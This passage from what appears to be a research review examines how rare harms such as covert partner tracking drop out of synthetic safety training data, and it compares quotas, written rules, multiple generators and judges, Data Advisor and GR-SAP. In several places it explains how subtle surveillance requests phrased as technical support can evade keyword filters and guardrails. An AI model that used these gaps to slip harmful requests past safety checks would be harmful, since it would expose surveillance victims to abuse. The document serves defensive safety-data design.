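The archive protects its examples from drift, and from selection if they bypass the filters. To make new examples resemble the archived ones, the developer also needs to use archived prompts as seeds. The archive can only preserve harms that somebody has put into it.

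People have to find or write the examples in the archive, even if it is small. If 0.1% of prompts involve partner control, reviewers would need to read about 50,000 random prompts to find 50 examples, so asking specialists to write them would probably be cheaper. At 50 examples each, 100 rare subcategories would need 5,000 examples, half of a 10,000-example training set. The developer would have to train on more data or accept fewer examples of common harms.

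People also have to maintain the archive, relabelling examples when the safety policy changes and adding new ones when technology changes, since a prompt about a synced tablet may become dated. Some entries may contain private information or dangerous instructions and need restricted access. If the developer keeps training the same model, the model may memorise the wording of ten prompts that return in every round. The archived examples cannot also serve as an independent test, so the reference set needs different prompts.

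### How much human data is enough

Researchers have proposed many ratios of human to synthetic data, but these ratios measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows for a regression problem that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. This is compatible with the results on accumulation, because error can stay within a limit and still stop falling. For example, a larger dataset averages out random mistakes but not a consistent mistake in a fixed share of the examples.

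One per cent of the 10,000 prompts is 100 examples, ten times the number about a rare harm such as partner control. If those 100 were requests for covert tracking that a model had wrongly labelled harmless, they could outweigh the ten correct examples while hardly affecting average accuracy.

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Adding roughly 1,024 synthetic examples reduced error on real text when they had 1,024 real examples or fewer, but when they had more, additional synthetic data almost always increased it. Both the number and the proportion of real examples affected the error, and the number explained more of its variation (an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for the proportion). The threshold of 1,024 comes from one model and one set of general instructions, so it is not a target for each harm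 category.

Other studies give very different safe proportions. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), an image-style generator trained on artificial ten-dimensional data remained stable when 90% of each round's data were fresh and real. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* found little loss with up to 20% synthetic data, but drops of 8–15% beyond 30%. It also reports that models became badly calibrated, meaning their confidence no longer matched their accuracy, before accuracy fell, which could be a useful early warning. But the paper wrongly describes the work of Shumailov and colleagues as a study of image generation, so its figures need independent confirmation.

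In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025), the best mixture is the one that minimises long-run prediction error in regression. That mixture may contain no examples of a rare harm.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study how the required ratio depends on the rarest content. In their model, fresh human and synthetic examples arrive in a fixed ratio μ, and the developer accumulates both. One step in their proof gives a minimum for each kind of content, which its share approaches or exceeds in the long run:

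minimum share = (μh − η) / (1 + μ)

Here h is the content's share of the human data, and η is a limit on the training error. If a tenth of the new data are human-written, μ is 1/9. Suppose partner control originally made up 0.1% of the data. With no training error, it would keep at least a tenth of that share, or one example in 10,000, even if the generator never produced any examples of it. This minimum is above zero only if the training error changes each share by less than about 0.011 percentage points.

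Their main theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that the whole distribution stays close to a stable one, but it requires far more human data. If training error is negligible and the generator samples without favouring common outputs, a ratio of human to synthetic examples slightly above 2/h² is sufficient. For h = 0.001, that means over two million human examples for every synthetic one. No developer could supply this, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and much less may be enough in practice.

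The theorem is still useful because its distance measure is sensitive to rare content. If two datasets each spread their examples evenly over 5,000 categories, with no category in common, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between their lists of proportions is only 0.02, because each proportion is tiny. The Fisher–Rao distance, which Marchi and colleagues use, is π/2, its maximum. They conclude that earlier work based on ordinary distance understated how much human data is needed.

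Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, reach a more hopeful result for developers who collect fresh human data in every round and keep everything. Let α be the human share of each new batch. Suppose that a model trained only on n real examples would have an error proportional to n^(−p). Then, apart from a logarithmic factor when α and p are equal, the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as

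t^(−min(p, α))

If p is 0.5 and 10% of each batch is human-written, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds by this formula. If 60% is human-written, it takes only four times as many. A small share of human data therefore prevents lasting collapse in theory but may help little over the few rounds a safety team runs.

The same paper proves that if the human data always have the same bias, the models converge to the biased distribution. If the people who write the fresh prompts never think of partner control, collecting more of their prompts will not bring examples of it back into the data. The models converge to the true distribution only if developers correct the bias over time.

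The overall ratio of human-written to generated examples is a poor guide to whether a particular harm will stay in the data. If about one in 1,000 human-written prompts concerns partner control, a training set of 10,000 examples that includes a random sample of 2,000 human-written prompts will contain about two such prompts on average from that sample, and there is a 14% chance that the sample will contain none. A developer who wants to keep that harm in the data needs to set a minimum number of human-written examples for it, whatever the overall ratio.

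### Quotas for combinations of risks

Quotas for each category, or for each cell in a grid of categories, counter drift between cells. If the developer keeps generating until every quota is full, the quotas also counter selection between cells. Retrying prompts that fail to get a refusal has a similar effect.

*AgentDoG* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has a taxonomy that would suit such a grid. It classifies each risk by its source (eight types, such as a malicious user or a corrupted tool), the way the agent fails (11 types, such as unauthorised disclosure of information) and the resulting harm (ten types, such as psychological or financial harm).

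Together these make 880 possible cells. Partner control has no category of its own, but an agent that reveals a wife's location to her husband would fit the cell for a malicious user, unauthorised disclosure and harm to privacy. An agent that helps him send intimidating messages would fit a different cell. A developer who filled both cells might include some partner-control examples without having listed partner control as a harm.

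Putting fifty examples in each cell would require 44,000 examples, though some combinations make little sense and need none. The quota also does not determine which examples go into a cell. A generator could fill the cell for malicious disclosure with requests for bank details, so the developer would still need a narrower quota, or archived examples, to guarantee that the cell covered partner control.

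### Written rules that list harms

A developer can give the generator a written description of each harm instead of old examples. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then used language models to generate training examples from it. The SingGuard Team's first pass, which used no seeds, worked similarly.

Written rules protect listed harms from drift because the rules stay the same from round to round. If every partner-control prompt disappeared from one batch, the rule requiring them would still apply to the next. Rules are also much easier to correct than data, since a developer who notices a missing harm can add a paragraph about it. But the generator may refuse to follow a rule, or a filter may reject the results, so selection can still remove the harm.

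Whether a model generates subtle cases depends on how the rule is worded. A rule against "helping someone monitor a partner without consent" may mostly produce requests for spyware. A developer could add to the rule that such requests often look like technical support questions, and include the family-plan question as an example.

Any list of harms also leaves some out. *SingGuard-NSFA* covers security threats to agents and deliberately excludes violence, pornography and drugs. It also omits threats that a guardrail cannot recognise from a single message. Its developers compared the taxonomy with three guidelines from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security standards, and found that it covered 8 of 10, 8 of 17 and 6 of 10 items. Such a comparison can reveal omissions before anyone generates data, unless the outside lists have the same gaps.

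The SingGuard classifier is also relatively easy to extend. Its developers can cover a new risk by training a small component, called a classification head, on top of a model whose parameters stay fixed. Increasing the number of heads from five to 50,000 added only nine milliseconds to the response time. This makes a gap easier to repair once someone has found it, but the new head still needs examples of the missing harm.

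### Several generators and judges

Generating data with several models can help keep rare harms in it, because one model may write examples that another refuses to write. If each model independently had a 50% chance of being unable to write partner-control prompts, a single model would leave the category empty half the time, while ten models would leave it empty only about once in 1,000 times. Real models, such as the 74 that the SingGuard Team used, share much of their training data and many of their safety rules, so their failures overlap and the gain is smaller.

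Using several generators works best with quotas. If only one of ten equally productive generators writes about partner control, the category's share of the combined data will be a tenth of its share of that generator's output. A quota for the category lets the developer take more examples from that generator. Both methods change which examples are selected, and neither adds harms the developer doesn't know to ask for.

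How judges vote also matters. The SingGuard team kept a test example if at least four of seven models agreed on its label. If independent judges correctly label 80% of subtle examples and 95% of clear ones, a majority vote of seven would keep subtle examples at 0.97 times the rate of clear ones, compared with 0.84 for a single judge. Majority voting should therefore select against subtle harms less than one strict filter does, unless most judges make the same mistake. In that case, several different acceptance criteria, as in the work on multiple rewards, may help more.

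### Data Advisor and its search for weaknesses

A developer can also have a model look for gaps while it generates the data. *Data Advisor* (2024) describes a method for safety data that repeats three steps:

1. An "advisor" model updates a written summary of the dataset to include the newest examples.
2. The advisor reads the summary and names a weakness, such as too few examples of cyberbullying.
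3. The generator writes new prompts about that weakness, and the loop begins again.

The researchers compared this with Self-Instruct, which draws examples from a growing pool without checking what the pool lacks. They used each method to generate 10,000 harmful prompts with the same Mistral model and had a safety-trained Llama 2 model write the answers. They then trained three models (Mistral, Llama 2 and Falcon, each with 7 billion parameters) on a roughly equal mixture of safety data and general instructions.

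They tested the trained models on harmful questions from two collections, CatQA and BeaverTails, and used the first version of Llama Guard to judge the answers. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Measure | Self-Instruct | Data Advisor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe answers, CatQA | 41.5 points | 51.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Gain in safe answers, BeaverTails | 26.7 points | 31.3 points | 4.6 points |

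Data Advisor also scored 1.6 points higher on a test of general knowledge, so the models did not become safer by losing general ability. On CatQA, the largest difference between the methods was 24 percentage points, for economic harm, followed by 20 points each for adult content, child abuse and illegal activity. On BeaverTails, the largest difference was 28 points, for organised crime and terrorism. CatQA has only 50 questions per category, so its largest difference amounts to 12 answers. The judge may also have missed some harms, since its taxonomy had only six categories.

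These results are good evidence that steering improves safety across broad categories, but weaker evidence about rare harms, because economic harm and terrorism are large subjects that most taxonomies list. The researchers did not report how many examples of each harm the two datasets contained.

In the Data Advisor prompts, 91.8% of eight-word sequences were distinct, compared with less than 42% in the Self-Instruct prompts. Data Advisor's figure was also higher than that of the human-written questions in CatQA. The Self-Instruct prompts were clearly repetitive, but these figures measure variety in wording and don't show which harms the data cover.

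The method counters drift because it can refill a category that has shrunk, and it partly counters selection because the advisor again requests what is missing. The advisor may also suggest a harm that nobody listed, which quotas and written rules cannot do. But it can only suggest harms that it recognises as harms. It also works from a summary. If the summary records that partner control is present but gives no count, the advisor may consider the subject covered after a single example.

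The generator stayed fixed and the pool kept growing, so the experiment does not show whether the loop would work if the generator or the advisor were also retrained on each round's data. A retrained advisor might gradually forget the harms that disappear from the data.

Later work has developed parts of this approach separately. The SingGuard pipeline uses many generators but replaces the open-ended search for weaknesses with a fixed list of risks. The 2026 work on iterative instruction tuning combines a search for weaknesses with retraining, but applies them to general instructions. Neither tests whether an advisor can keep a rare harm in safety data over several rounds of retraining.

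### Regenerating a model's original safety data

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model could help preserve its refusals by mixing in the original safety data, but the company that made the model has rarely published those data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model generate substitute data before fine-tuning begins.

The researchers prompt the model to write safety-related requests, then remove near-duplicates, requests that are unusually predictable or unpredictable, and requests that have little to do with a list of safety keywords. The same model answers the remaining requests. A guardrail marks the unsafe answers, and the researchers replace these with safe ones. They found that correcting the unsafe examples made the final model safer than discarding them did.

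The corrected examples are called "difficult" cases because the model originally got them wrong. They usually make up less than 10% of the regenerated data, but the researchers try to draw half of the safety examples from them. If difficult cases make up 8% of the data, this makes each one about 11 times as likely to enter the training set as an easy one. This counters the tendency to filter out requests that a model handles badly.

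The researchers fine-tuned four models on mathematics, medicine and other tasks, with safety data making up 10% of each training mixture. The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses afterwards. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets used for comparison.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
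| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

GR-SAP gave the lowest rate for three of the four models. For OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data, GR-SAP's rate was slightly lower than the 0.60% from the original safety data. Performance on the main tasks usually changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's accuracy on one language test fell from 82% to 73%.

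These averages do not show whether the regenerated data cover rare harms. Fang and colleagues argue that their data are a reliable substitute because they differ little from the original. They measure the difference between the two sets of requests by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to which a category with share p in the original and q in the substitute contributes

p × ln(p/q)

If partner control falls from 0.1% to 0.001% of the requests, it adds only about 0.005 to the divergence. The divergence becomes infinite if the category disappears, but the researchers do not calculate it directly for text. They infer that it is small from the average similarity in meaning between the two datasets, which would barely change if a rare harm disappeared.

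The method may also select against subtle requests. The keyword filter could remove the question about finding a wife's location through a family plan because it resembles technical support. If the question passes the filter, the model may answer it and the guardrail may not flag the answer. The exchange would then enter the data as an easy, safe example and teach the model to answer similar requests.

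GR-SAP is therefore better suited to preserving refusals that a model already gives than to restoring a missing harm. If a developer repeated the process, with each fine-tuned model writing the safety data for the next, drift and selection could act in every round. Researchers could check the first round using the published data for OLMo 2. They could sort the original and regenerated requests by harm category and see whether the rarest categories in the original still appear in the regenerated set.
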